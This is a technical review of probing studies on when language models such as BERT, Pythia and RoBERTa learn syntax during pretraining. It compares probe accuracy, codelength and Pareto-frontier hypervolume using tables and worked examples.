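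Their probe simplifies a standard parser by removing the part that reads the sentence as a sequence, so information about context has to come from the representation. One MLP processes every word as a possible head (the word that others depend on), and a second processes every word as a possible dependent. A matrix then scores each pair, and the probe converts these scores into probabilities over the possible heads for each word. Accuracy is the share of words for which the probe picks the correct head.

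The table gives the English hypervolumes, with memorisation of shuffled labels as the measure of complexity.

| Representation | Part of speech | Arc labelling | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| FastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Random vectors | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot vectors | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

BERT's lead over fastText grew from 0.04 on part of speech to 0.17 on parsing. FastText was hardly better than random vectors for parsing, so knowing more about each word in isolation helps little. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Marathi was the exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. A shortage of data may be the cause, since Pimentel and Cotterell's learning curves for Marathi part-of-speech tags had not levelled off by the end of the treebank.

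*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) comes closer to a step-0 comparison by probing BERT before and after resetting its layers to random weights. With an MLP probe, resetting everything above the word embeddings lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 3.7 points, from 90.3% to 86.5%, but lowered the parsing score by 22.6 points, from 76.7% to 54.1%. Resetting the embeddings too, as in a true step-0 model, widened the part-of-speech gap to 21 points. Probing an easy task such as part-of-speech tagging can therefore detect that a model has learned about words, but may miss most of what it has learned about combining them.

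No measure can fix this, because codelength, V-information and hypervolume all depend on the labels. If word identity and a little local context are enough to predict the labels, a model that learns to connect distant clauses won't necessarily make the labels easier to predict. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar contrast with fine-tuning, which trains the whole model on the task. A model starting from random weights could reach final performance on part of speech, while performance on dependencies kept benefiting from pretraining up to the last step.

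The drawback of harder tasks is that they need more capable probes, which can learn more of the task themselves, so a baseline such as random vectors or step 0 becomes more important. A fair test of whether accuracy gives too early a date for syntax learning also has to use the same labels for accuracy and codelength. If codelength on parses levelled off later than accuracy on tags, the reason could be that parsing takes longer to learn, and accuracy on parses might level off just as late.

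### A frontier at two checkpoints

Suppose a researcher measures complexity on a scale from 0 to 1 and trains probes at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, accuracy reaches 0.70 at complexity 0.2 and 0.90 at complexity 0.6. At the later one, it reaches the same accuracies at complexities 0.1 and 0.3. The table gives the best accuracy within each range of complexity.

| Complexity | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
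|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hypervolume | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The hypervolume is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.77 at the later one. Someone who trained only the most complex probe would get 0.90 accuracy at both checkpoints and conclude that nothing had changed.

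The size of the increase depends on the maximum complexity. If the researcher had allowed probes up to complexity 2 and none did better than 0.90, the hypervolumes would be 0.77 and 0.835, and the increase would be half as large. Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm at 400 for the tagging tasks. Any cap is acceptable for a series of checkpoints if it stays the same, but hypervolumes from studies with different caps aren't comparable.

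In the example, both complexities are exactly half as large at the later checkpoint. If the measure is the nuclear norm, doubling the hidden states would produce the same result without any change in how they encode syntax. Rank doesn't change when the hidden states are scaled up, so it is the safer choice for comparing checkpoints. With the nuclear norm, the researcher should rescale the hidden states first, as for codelength.

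### Comparison with codelength

The variational code also balances a probe's complexity against its errors, but it finds only the probe with the lowest total number of bits, so changes elsewhere on the frontier may not affect the codelength. Suppose a small probe uses 100 bits for the model and 900 for the data, while a larger one uses 400 for each. The codelength is 800 bits, from the larger probe. If the small probe later uses only 720 bits for the data, its total falls to 820, but the codelength is still 800. A frontier would show that simple probes had improved.

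Pareto frontiers can also show that two checkpoints rank differently depending on probe complexity. If their frontiers cross, one checkpoint may give higher accuracy with simple probes and the other with complex ones, so neither has more readable syntax overall. Hypervolume and codelength don't show this crossing because each reduces a checkpoint to a single number.

A frontier that plots accuracy still misses gains in confidence, which codelength includes. Plotting cross-entropy instead would capture them. Cao and colleagues combine the approaches differently, by measuring complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe. Their own probe switches off parts of BERT until what remains performs the task, and they report high accuracy with only 72 bits. That figure covers the choice of parts to switch off but not the classifier on top, so it isn't a full codelength.

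A Pareto frontier doesn't show which level of probe complexity is relevant to how the model works. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* recommends giving the probe the same architecture as the component that might use the information, such as an attention head. The model's architecture, rather than the data, then determines the probe's complexity. However, the probe only shows what the component could extract, not whether it does. BERT's own attention heads, for example, did not compute weights that closely resembled syntax trees.

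### The cost of tracing frontiers over pretraining

No published study appears to trace a Pareto frontier or hypervolume over a language model's pretraining. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, probed checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM for part of speech, number and gender, but always with the 50 most informative neurons, and so at only one level of complexity. They chose the neurons one at a time, so recording the accuracy after each addition would have given a curve of accuracy against number of neurons.

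In *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, Matsuda and Asahara tracked full dependency parsing, the harder task that Pimentel and colleagues recommend. At 24 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, they trained small add-on weights that let the model write out parses in 33 languages. In English, relations such as subject and adjectival modifier came first, and most clausal relations came later. Indirect objects and clausal subjects were late and unstable, but the English test set has only 71 indirect objects and 25 clausal subjects. Matsuda and Asahara used one kind of add-on throughout, so their results show when parsing improved but not whether simpler probes became able to do it.

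Computing time is probably one reason for the gap. Matsuda and Asahara's experiments took about 1,600 hours on H100 processors, or roughly two hours for each language and checkpoint. Repeating them at 50 levels of complexity would take about 80,000 hours. Linear probes take far less time, but the number of runs grows in the same way. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' 2,610 runs would become 130,500 with 50 probes for each model and task, and measuring memorisation would require a second run for every probe.

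A coarser frontier would be feasible, requiring 250 runs for five rank limits (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), ten checkpoints and five seeds on one task. The checkpoints should cluster around the point where accuracy levels off, because the frontier could show something there that accuracy doesn't.

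## Codelength across BERT checkpoints: continued compression after accuracy levels off

The main evidence that codelength can keep falling after probe scores level off comes from Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, who followed BERT through two million steps of pretraining. Their part-of-speech score converged within about 10,000 steps, but the codelength of the same labels kept falling. It is less clear how much of the later fall reflects syntax. Some of it probably comes from better knowledge of nouns. The study also reports only the total codelength, without separating the part that encodes the labels from the part that encodes the probe.

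### Models and checkpoints

The study started from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. Each model has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and was pretrained for twice as long as the original BERT. The set includes 29 checkpoints for each of five seeds, the first at step 0 and the second at step 20,000. In initial tests, many probes had nearly reached their final scores by step 20,000.

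To fill this gap, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained new models from the same five sets of starting weights. They saved a checkpoint at step 10, then every 100 steps up to step 1,000, and then every 1,000 steps. This added 29 checkpoints per seed, bringing the total to 290 models.

The official models' training text isn't public, so the researchers trained the new models on a similar corpus built from Wikipedia and a collection of books. To check the match, they continued training to step 40,000, and the probe scores of the overlapping checkpoints followed the same curve. The first 10,000 steps cover about 133 million tokens, or 0.5% of the full run.

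### Probes and labels

Two of the nine tasks are syntactic. The part-of-speech task used 51 classes from OntoNotes, and the dependency task used 36 from the English Web Treebank. The dependency probe received the vector of a single word and predicted that word's relation to its head. For "cats" in "These cats live in that house", it should predict "nominal subject", but it doesn't have to find the verb, which makes the task much easier than full parsing.

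Each probe first combines the vectors from the embedding layer and all 12 layers above it into a weighted average, h′ = Σ αᵢhᵢ, and learns the weights αᵢ during training. It then multiplies h′ by a matrix with 768 rows and one column per class, which has about 39,000 weights for part of speech and 28,000 for dependencies. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues kept the probes linear to compare the directions that different probes use.

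They used the variational code with the 1/|z| prior, which largely removes the effect of vector size. Training ran for at most 30 epochs and stopped earlier if the loss on separate development data no longer fell. BERT splits many words into several tokens, and the probe predicted the word's label from each one, so a rare or long word can count several times in both F1 and codelength.

### F1 and codelength over two million steps

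The models' own training losses began to fall after about 100 steps, but the probes improved little until step 1,000. Macro-F1 then rose steeply until about step 10,000 and more slowly afterwards. The timing varied by task:

| Task | Course of macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | Above 90% of its final value within 10,000 steps |
| Dependency relations | Most of the gain by 10,000 steps, convergence near 100,000 |
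| Semantic tags | Similar to part of speech, with more variation |
| Topic | Above 90% of its final value within 10,000 steps |
| Coreference | Most of the gain by 10,000 steps, convergence near 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still rising after 100,000 steps |
| Sentiment | Early growth and a small further gain after 100,000 steps |
| Inference between sentences | Early growth and a small further gain after 100,000 steps |
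| Question answering | Mostly near chance, with some gain after 100,000 steps |

The codelength curves had broadly the same shape, but the part-of-speech codelength kept falling after step 10,000, when F1 had converged. Codelength also continued to fall for coreference, question answering and inference, although F1 on these tasks improved little.

The paper shows the later fall in part-of-speech codelength only in a plot, as a percentage of the step-0 codelength, and gives no figures for it. It reports that most tasks came close to 90% of their final F1 and codelength within 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Since lower codelength is better, this presumably means 90% of the total fall, so most of the compression also happened early.

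A late change that is small on this scale could still be important. If codelength fell from 25% to 20% of its step-0 value, the change would be only a sixteenth of the total fall from 100%, but it would remove a fifth of the remaining bits. The plot's logarithmic time axis, however, makes the late fall look faster than it was, because the steps from 10,000 to two million take up just over a third of the axis but make up 99.5% of pretraining.

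The step-0 baseline was high for some tasks. Coreference and part of speech both started above 0.60 F1, which the researchers attribute to memorisation of the random word embeddings. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with probes on three sets of numeric tasks scoring 0.86 to 0.89 at step 0, probably because they learned a value for each number from its token. A high baseline also affects what "converged" means.

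### Two standards of convergence

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count F1 as converged once it passes 90% of its final value. This is a loose standard for a score that starts at 0.60. If the final F1 is 0.90, for example, the threshold is 0.81, which the probe reaches after only 70% of its total improvement.

Suppose also that the codelength ratio is 30% at that checkpoint and 20% at the end. Codelength has fallen by 70 of the 80 points it will eventually fall, or 87.5%. A researcher could truthfully report that F1 had converged while codelength was still falling, even though codelength had completed more of its total change than F1 had.

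These numbers are invented, and the real F1 curve may have been flatter, since the scores for most parts of speech hardly changed after step 10,000. But the example shows why both measures should be judged by the same standard. One option is to calculate how much of its total change each measure has completed at every checkpoint, along with its variation between seeds. If codelength lagged behind F1 on that scale, the case for a later date would be stronger. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a given improvement in F1 has no fixed equivalent in bits.

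### How far the probes' directions moved

A linear probe reads only certain directions in the model's vectors, and together these directions form a subspace. To see whether the subspace changes during pretraining, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared probes from different checkpoints. The method has three steps:

1. For probes A and B, find sets of perpendicular directions of length 1, Q_A and Q_B, that span the two subspaces.
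2. Multiply them to get M = Q_AᵀQ_B.
3. Take the singular values σ of M, which are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, and convert them into angles with arccos(σ).

Suppose the vectors have three coordinates. Probe A reads the first and second, while probe B reads the first and a direction halfway between the second and third. The singular values are 1 and about 0.71, so the angles are 0 and 45 degrees. These angles don't depend on the size of a probe's weights or on how it combines its directions to produce the label scores. The study plots a single number for each comparison.

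The subspaces changed a great deal in the first 100 steps and less from step 100 to step 1,000. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, the angle between subspaces at consecutive checkpoints was about 45 degrees. By the end of pretraining, it had fallen to between 5 and 20 degrees.

These figures are per interval, and the intervals differ greatly in length. Checkpoints in the steep phase are 1,000 steps apart, while the official ones after step 20,000 are on average more than 70,000 steps apart. The subspaces were still moving at the end, but their average movement per step was less than a hundredth of what it was in the steep phase.

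The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, may explain part of this pattern. It rose over the first 10,000 steps and then fell until the end of pretraining. It can't explain the whole pattern, since the large early change happened while the learning rate was still low.

### What an angle can show

A large angle between the old and new probes doesn't necessarily mean that the syntactic labels have become easier or harder to separate. If training rotated all of a model's vectors together, the best linear probe would rotate with them and make the same predictions.

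A late shift of 5 to 20 degrees in the subspace is weak evidence that the model was still reorganising syntax, because the study's own comparisons suggest that much larger angles can leave probe scores almost unchanged. The new models and the official ones had the same starting weights and similar training text, and their probe scores matched closely even though their subspaces were about 60 degrees apart.

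At the same step, the subspaces of models with different seeds were more than 80 degrees apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the starting weights affect the subspaces more than small differences in the training data do. But unrelated subspaces would be about as far apart, since by a rough calculation two random 51-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average angle of about 77 degrees. The result shows that the five models don't share a coordinate system, but it doesn't show whether they organise syntax in the same way. Müller-Eberstein (2024), in *Quantifying Linguistic Variation*, similarly warns that comparisons between probes are consistent within one model but not between models with different starting weights.

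Even within one model, some of the angle may come from the probes, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds could find slightly different directions. Measuring the angle between them would show how much of the 5 to 20 degrees late in training is probe noise. Changes in the layer weights can also rotate the subspace, because they give the probe a different mixture of layers.

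The angles between the subspaces for different tasks are somewhat more informative. The part-of-speech and dependency probes use very similar subspaces. Overlaps between related tasks grew between 10,000 and 100,000 steps and weakened towards the end, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret as specialisation. This is probably the study's best evidence that representations of syntax were reorganised late in pretraining. However, the pattern of overlaps was already present at step 0, before any training, so part of it must come from the data and the probes, for example because both syntactic probes rely on word identity.

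### Layer weights over pretraining

The learned weights αᵢ show which layers a probe uses. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues summarise them by their centre of gravity, Σ αᵢi, where i is the layer number. The centre runs from 0, if the probe uses only the embeddings, to 12, if it uses only the last layer. A centre of 6 can mean that the probe uses only layer 6 or uses layers 4 and 8 equally. At the first checkpoints, the dependency probe put heavy weight on both early and late layers.

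Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity moved into the lower half of the model for every task. It then rose with F1 until about step 10,000. After that, the tasks slowly separated, with syntax and word meaning settling near the middle layers, topic moving lower, and sentiment and inference moving higher. Their positions stabilised only by about step 500,000, roughly fifty times as many steps as part-of-speech F1 took to converge.

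The centre of gravity varied little between seeds, even though the subspaces were almost perpendicular. A given kind of information was therefore easiest to extract at similar depths in models with different seeds, although the directions encoding it differed. This makes layer position a better basis than angles for comparing these models. The part-of-speech probe still used a wide range of layers at the end of pretraining, so no single layer held all the relevant information.

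By this measure, syntax settles later in pretraining than by any other in the study. But a shift between layers doesn't show that the labels became easier to read overall, and it can also result from a change in the relative size of the layers' vectors. The shift is a problem for researchers who probe one fixed layer, since a late rise or fall in their score may only mean that the information has moved between layers.

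### Nouns and clauses improved late

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also calculated F1 for groups of classes. Scores for most parts of speech changed little after step 10,000, but those for nouns continued to improve. The noun category appears to include proper names, since the plot has no separate category for them. Named-entity scores followed a similar pattern, stabilising early for numbers and times but rising later for people, organisations, products and events.

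The researchers attribute these late gains to knowledge of the world. English has few determiners and pronouns, so a model sees all of them many times early in training. New names and technical terms keep appearing, and the model may take much longer to learn that an unfamiliar word is a company or a product. This knowledge helps a part-of-speech probe distinguish proper names from common nouns, but it is hardly knowledge of sentence structure.

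The dependency results are better evidence of late syntax learning. Function-word relations, such as the link between a determiner and its noun, converged early. Relations between clauses converged later, near step 100,000, and modifiers made stronger gains from then on. Nominal relations, such as subject and object, also continued to improve. Sentiment and inference improved at about the same time, which leads Müller-Eberstein and colleagues to hypothesize that the model was learning to use more distant context.

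F1 alone could detect these late dependency gains, but averaging over all classes had obscured them. Scoring each relation separately may therefore be as useful as switching to a different measure for finding when a model learns syntax.

The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its codelength result might suggest. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues say that the model acquires syntactic knowledge rapidly, within about 0.5% of pretraining, and that later gains come mainly from open-domain knowledge. They also say that the subspaces keep changing even when performance suggests they have stopped, but they don't conclude that syntax is learned at the end of pretraining.

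### Why the code could shorten without new syntax

The late improvement in nouns could shorten the part-of-speech code considerably without visibly raising F1, because macro-F1 weights all classes equally. The data part of the codelength sums the bits needed to encode each token's label, so common classes such as nouns dominate it. In an example from Müller-Eberstein's thesis, one of three labels covers 98% of the data, and a classifier that always predicts it gets a macro-F1 of only about 33%.

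Suppose that nouns make up 30% of the labels and take 0.20 bits each to encode, while the other labels take 0.06 bits each. The average codelength is 0.102 bits per label. If later training halves the codelength of each noun label, the average falls by 29%, to 0.072 bits. OntoNotes has four noun tags, for singular and plural common and proper nouns. If the F1 score for each tag rises by 0.02, macro-F1 over all 51 classes rises by less than 0.002. Codelength would then appear to keep falling after F1 had converged, although all of the change came from one part of speech.

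Researchers could test this by calculating the data codelength separately for each part of speech. If it fell only for nouns, the likely explanation would be better vocabulary. A drop for words that can be more than one part of speech, such as "live", would be stronger evidence that the model was using context better.

Codelength may also have kept falling because the probe became more confident in its predictions. This could be a real improvement if the model was separating the classes more cleanly, but ordinary cross-entropy would show it too. The published curves don't show whether the number of bits needed to describe the probe also changed. If only the bits needed to describe the labels given the probe fell late in pretraining, the study would support using cross-entropy instead of F1, and codelength would have added little. A late fall in the bits needed to describe the probe would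 support the claim that syntax had become easier to extract.

The model cost could also fall for reasons specific to the method. The prior favours probes that use few of the 768 coordinates. If training concentrated part-of-speech information in fewer coordinates, the code would shorten even if the labels were no easier to separate with an unrestricted linear probe. The cost could also fall across checkpoints if the probes on early checkpoints had not finished shrinking.

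Tests on other kinds of text also give little support to the idea that the encoding of syntax became more robust without a change in F1. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on news and magazines and tested them on conversations and web text. They also tested dependency probes on tweets. A more robust encoding might have improved these scores after scores on familiar text had levelled off. The scores were lower than on familiar text but followed similar curves, and there was no obvious period in which only they improved.

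The fine-tuning results give some support to the opposite view, because pretraining beyond step 20,000 still improved performance on dependencies. The researchers tested no checkpoints between step 20,000 and the last one, so the results don't show when the improvement happened. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so the later checkpoint may have been better partly because it was easier to adapt.

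*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in Pythia-6.9B, a GPT-type model, probe accuracy on inflection (such as whether a noun is plural) stayed high throughout pretraining, while selectivity differed clearly between early and late checkpoints. Accuracy on a word's dictionary form fell over the same period. The representations therefore changed while inflection accuracy stayed high, but the change may have been mainly a loss of information about word identity, which also raises selectivity.

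### The study's limits

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues point out that linear probes may miss more complex information. This is most obvious for question answering, where their probes barely beat chance, but it could also matter for syntax. If a relation became linearly readable only late in pretraining, as in the XOR example, a linear probe's codelength would fall late, while an MLP's might level off much earlier. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could have used the variational code with nonlinear probes, but then they couldn't have compared the probes' subspaces in the same way.

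The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not test whether BERT uses the same information as the probes when it predicts words. They recommend targeted interventions during training for studying how a particular ability develops. An experiment could, for instance, suppress a syntactic feature as it develops and check whether codelength and the model's grammatical behaviour both change.

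All 290 models have the same architecture and size, so the five seeds show that the curves are repeatable, but not that they apply to other kinds of model. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues expected larger GPT-type models to learn in a similar way. They looked at some of the public checkpoints, but probe performance had already converged at the earliest one available, so they could not see how it developed.

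## Pythia and RoBERTa: codelength and accuracy level off together

In two other studies, codelength did not place syntax learning later than ordinary probe scores did. One used the same kind of probe as the BERT study to follow Pythia, a family of GPT-type models, through pretraining. The other, older study compared finished RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. Neither refutes the BERT result. The late fall in BERT's codelength may have been small, and differences between the training runs could explain why Pythia showed no such fall.

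### Fifty Pythia training runs

The research group EleutherAI released Pythia so that others could study how language models learn. Each model trains on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. Public checkpoints are available for step 0, for every power of two from 1 to 512, and then for every 1,000 steps. They therefore cover the early phase that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues could not observe in GPT-type models.

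*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size. A new seed changes both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches. The probing follows the earlier design of co-author Müller-Eberstein, which trains a linear probe on a learned mixture of layers and measures codelength with the variational code. It covers seven of the nine earlier tasks, leaving out question answering and inference. The part-of-speech and dependency labels come from the same datasets as before.

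Macro-F1 and the codelength ratio both began to improve near step 1,000. Macro-F1 rose rapidly until about step 10,000 and then stayed level for most tasks, except in the smaller models. The codelength ratio also stabilized near step 10,000, so for these models the two measures place learning at about the same time in training.

The final codelength ratios for part of speech, dependencies and coreference were similar at all five model sizes, so extra parameters did little to make syntactic labels easier for a probe to predict, at least within this range. On semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, models above 100 million parameters had ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than the smaller models.

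### Changes after step 10,000

The probes' subspaces kept moving after both scores had settled. The angle between the subspaces at consecutive checkpoints peaked around step 2,000, at the end of the learning rate's warm-up, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly followed the learning rate, so some of the movement in Pythia may reflect the size of the weight updates and have little to do with syntax. In BERT, the largest shifts came while the learning rate was still low.

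The models' answers to multiple-choice questions also grew closer to those of the finished model from step 10,000 until the end of training. This shows that the models were still learning when codelength levelled off, but it isn't evidence about syntax either, because the questions test reading, science and common sense.

A late decline in performance may have hidden some compression in the smaller models. Benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model except the one with 410 million parameters. Earlier research attributes such declines to representations having too few dimensions for the model's output layer. In the 14-million-parameter model, late shifts in the subspace sometimes came with worse F1 and codelength. The 410-million-parameter model is a better test of whether compression continues, although two of its ten runs were unstable, with spikes in training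 loss and sudden drops in accuracy.

The curves were very similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles. But these correlations are a poor measure of similarity at the end of training, because each one combines all tasks and checkpoints, so the large early improvement and the differences between tasks dominate it. Suppose two models both have a codelength ratio of 100% at ten early checkpoints. If the first model's ratio then falls steadily from 30% to 20% over ten later checkpoints while the second's stays at 25%, the correlation is still 0.998.

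### Grammatical errors in Pythia

In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues also measured codelength in Pythia, but they used the online code and different labels. They averaged the token vectors of each sentence and trained an MLP on the averages to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one task, for example, the correct labels were grammatical for "Chad slows the cart" and ungrammatical for "Chad disappears the cart". The models had 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

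Most of the rise in compression came before 41 billion tokens, or about step 20,000, with no notable improvement afterwards. A plateau in compression is stronger evidence that learning has levelled off than a plateau in the codelength ratio, because compression magnifies small changes late in training. If codelength fell from 12.5% to 10% of the uniform code, compression would rise from 8 to 10. In the last layer of the two smaller models, compression fell after about 150 to 180 billion tokens.

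Earlier in training, accuracy improved sooner than codelength. On a task about coordinate structures, the last layer of the 160-million-parameter model gave 95.25% accuracy at step 512, when compression was only 3.77. In the finished model, the layers averaged 97.55% accuracy, but their compression ranged from 2.1 to 10. Accuracy therefore didn't reflect large differences in compression, though compression also stopped rising after about a seventh of pretraining.

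The high accuracy at step 512 may have little to do with syntax. In the example pair, the grammatical sentence begins "What paintings has Melissa" and the ungrammatical one begins "What has Melissa". If the other pairs are similar, a probe could do well by recognising the opening words.

Compression can also stay flat because a task is too hard for the probe. On a mixture of four kinds of agreement error, compression stayed below 2 in all three models throughout training, but this plateau doesn't mean the models had finished learning agreement.

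### RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text

Five years before the Pythia study, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) examined whether codelength keeps improving as a model gets more text. It used twelve RoBERTa models, three trained on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also included the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three models with random weights.

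The ten tasks came from the edge-probing suite that Voita and Titov also used. The syntactic tasks were labeling parts of speech, dependencies and constituents (phrase types). An MLP predicted whether each possible label applied. Zhang and colleagues computed the online code with the same eleven blocks as Voita and Titov.

They found that the overall curves for probe scores and codelength looked much the same, with most of the improvement below 100 million words. They had expected codelength to improve later, because other experiments had suggested that RoBERTa encodes many linguistic features long before it tends to use them. Syntax needed the least text. By their estimate, about 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement in syntactic probe scores, and the codelength of syntactic labels also fell sooner than the average.

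If codelength leveled off only after two or three times as much text as accuracy did, the lag could have gone unnoticed, because the amounts of text increase by factors of ten or more. The estimate of 10 million words comes from a smooth curve fitted to only six amounts, counting zero.

### Model cost and data cost as the text grows

Zhang and colleagues also split the codelength into a data part and a model part, which neither the BERT study nor the Pythia study did in its published curves. The data part shrank steadily as the amount of text grew. The model part, which describes the probe, was generally shortest for the random models, so pretraining at first tended to lengthen it. With more text, it shrank again on some tasks but not on others.

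The model part of the codelength is small for random models because when a probe can learn almost nothing from the representations, there is almost nothing to send. This explanation fits hard tasks better than part of speech, where a probe can often do fairly well on an untrained model by memorising words. In either case, a small model part is a sign of accessible syntax only if the probe also performs well.

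An invented example shows why total codelength then behaves much like an ordinary probe's loss:

| Model | Data cost (kbits) | Model cost (kbits) | Total (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Some pretraining text | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Much more text | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The total falls by 660 kbits from the first row to the last, entirely because the data cost falls, as the model cost rises by 40 kbits. The labels did become easier to learn between the second and third rows, but on a plot of the total this would be hard to distinguish from a falling loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the data cost varied much more than the model cost on most tasks, and said this was why the two curves looked alike.

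They avoided concluding that syntax had stopped becoming more accessible. The model cost fell on some tasks, which could mean that accessibility was still increasing, but the pattern was inconsistent. They also warned against comparing model costs alone, because the method doesn't minimise the model cost separately.

The 2021 conference version reaches the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe the fall in model cost as relatively small, but they still don't rule out that accessibility improves with very large amounts of text. They suggest measuring codelength while fine-tuning the whole model, or using Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length.

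The data cost may also account for most of the late fall in BERT's codelength, although that study used a different code and a different kind of probe.

### More words and more steps

Each RoBERTa model is the end result of its own training run, which its developers stopped when the model's predictions on held-out text no longer improved. A model given 1 million words may have been trained on them many times. A later checkpoint of a single run has had more weight updates than an earlier one, and often more new text, but the run may still be far from finished.

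The RoBERTa study therefore measures how much text a model needs before syntax becomes easy for a probe to read, but it can't show when this happens during training. In the 100-million-word model, for example, codelength could have kept falling for many passes through the text after accuracy levelled off, and testing only the finished model would not reveal this. In their 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on T5, another language model, suggesting that the number of updates can matter more than the amount of distinct text, within limits.

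The NYU researchers who built the twelve smaller models report that they varied model size, number of steps, learning rate and batch size as well as the amount of text, and kept the three best models for each amount. The 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters and the others have 125 million (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021, *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*). Part of the improvement between 1 million and 10 million words may therefore come from the larger model.

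Pérez-Mayos and colleagues tested the same twelve models with a structural probe, which predicts the whole syntax tree from distances between word vectors. The table compares their results with two other measures. The tree score is the percentage of links in the correct tree that the probe found, ignoring their direction and labels. BLiMP, which Zhang and colleagues used, tests whether the model itself gives a grammatical sentence a higher score than an ungrammatical one. The tree and BLiMP scores are averages over the three models of each kind, except for the original RoBERTa. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, and the table shows it for the best model in each group.

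| Words of text | Tree score (%) | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.2 | 58.6 | 134.18 |
| 10 million | 61.2 | 72.0 | 10.78 |
| 100 million | 69.3 | 78.4 | 4.61 |
| 1 billion | 73.6 | 81.8 | 3.84 |
| 30 billion | – | 85.4 | 3.41 |

The tree score rose by 8 points from 10 million to 100 million words, although the simpler syntactic probes had already made about 90% of their improvement. It rose by another 4 points with 1 billion words, but this gain is less certain because the three largest models ranged from 70.8% to 77.2%. BLiMP accuracy kept rising until 30 billion words, when it was still about 3 points below human accuracy.

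Both of these measures are forms of accuracy. In these models, a harder test of syntax showed learning later in pretraining, while codelength on the easier labels did not. The choice of labels may therefore affect when syntax appears to be learned more than the choice between accuracy and codelength does.

### Reasons for the different BERT result

The table compares the three main studies.

| | Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | van der Wal and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
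|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT | Pythia | RoBERTa |
| What increases | Steps, to 2 million | Steps, to 143,000 | Words, to 30 billion |
| Code and probe | Variational, linear | Variational, linear | Online, MLP |
| Probe scores level off | Near step 10,000 for part of speech | Near step 10,000 for most tasks | Mostly by 100 million words |
| Codelength levels off | Later for part of speech | Near step 10,000 | Mostly by 100 million words |

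The BERT and Pythia results may differ less than their descriptions suggest. Neither paper gives figures for the late change in codelength. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues emphasise that the part-of-speech codelength kept falling, while van der Wal and colleagues describe the values near step 10,000 as close to final. A ratio that fell to 25% by step 10,000 and to 20% by the end, for example, could fit either description.

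The scale of the plots makes this more likely. BERT trained for 200 times as many steps as its part-of-speech F1 took to converge, compared with about 14 times for Pythia. If codelength fell by the same amount for every tenfold increase in steps, the fall after step 10,000 would be about twice as large in BERT. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it with the published data by comparing both models over the same range, such as steps 10,000 to 143,000.

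Another explanation, also conjectural, is that the point at which F1 levels off depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. F1 levelled off at about the same step in Pythia and BERT, although Pythia had seen far more text. By step 10,000, Pythia had seen about 21 billion tokens and BERT about 133 million, by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' count. Even if every BERT example had been 512 tokens long, the maximum, BERT would have seen only 1.3 billion.

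The late compression in BERT may depend more on how much text the model has seen. If it came mainly from learning names and technical terms, Pythia could have learned most of them by step 10,000, because its batches contained much more text than BERT's. Codelength would then lag behind F1 in a model trained with small batches, while the two would level off together in a model trained with large ones. Training the same model with several batch sizes would test this.

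The training objective could also matter. BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, while Pythia uses only those before it. In "a live broadcast", the word "broadcast" helps to show that "live" is an adjective, but Pythia's vector for "live" can't include that information. Pythia may therefore sooner reach the limit of what it can encode about part of speech. None of these studies isolated this effect. RoBERTa has the same kind of objective as BERT and showed no lag, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because that study compared amounts of training text.

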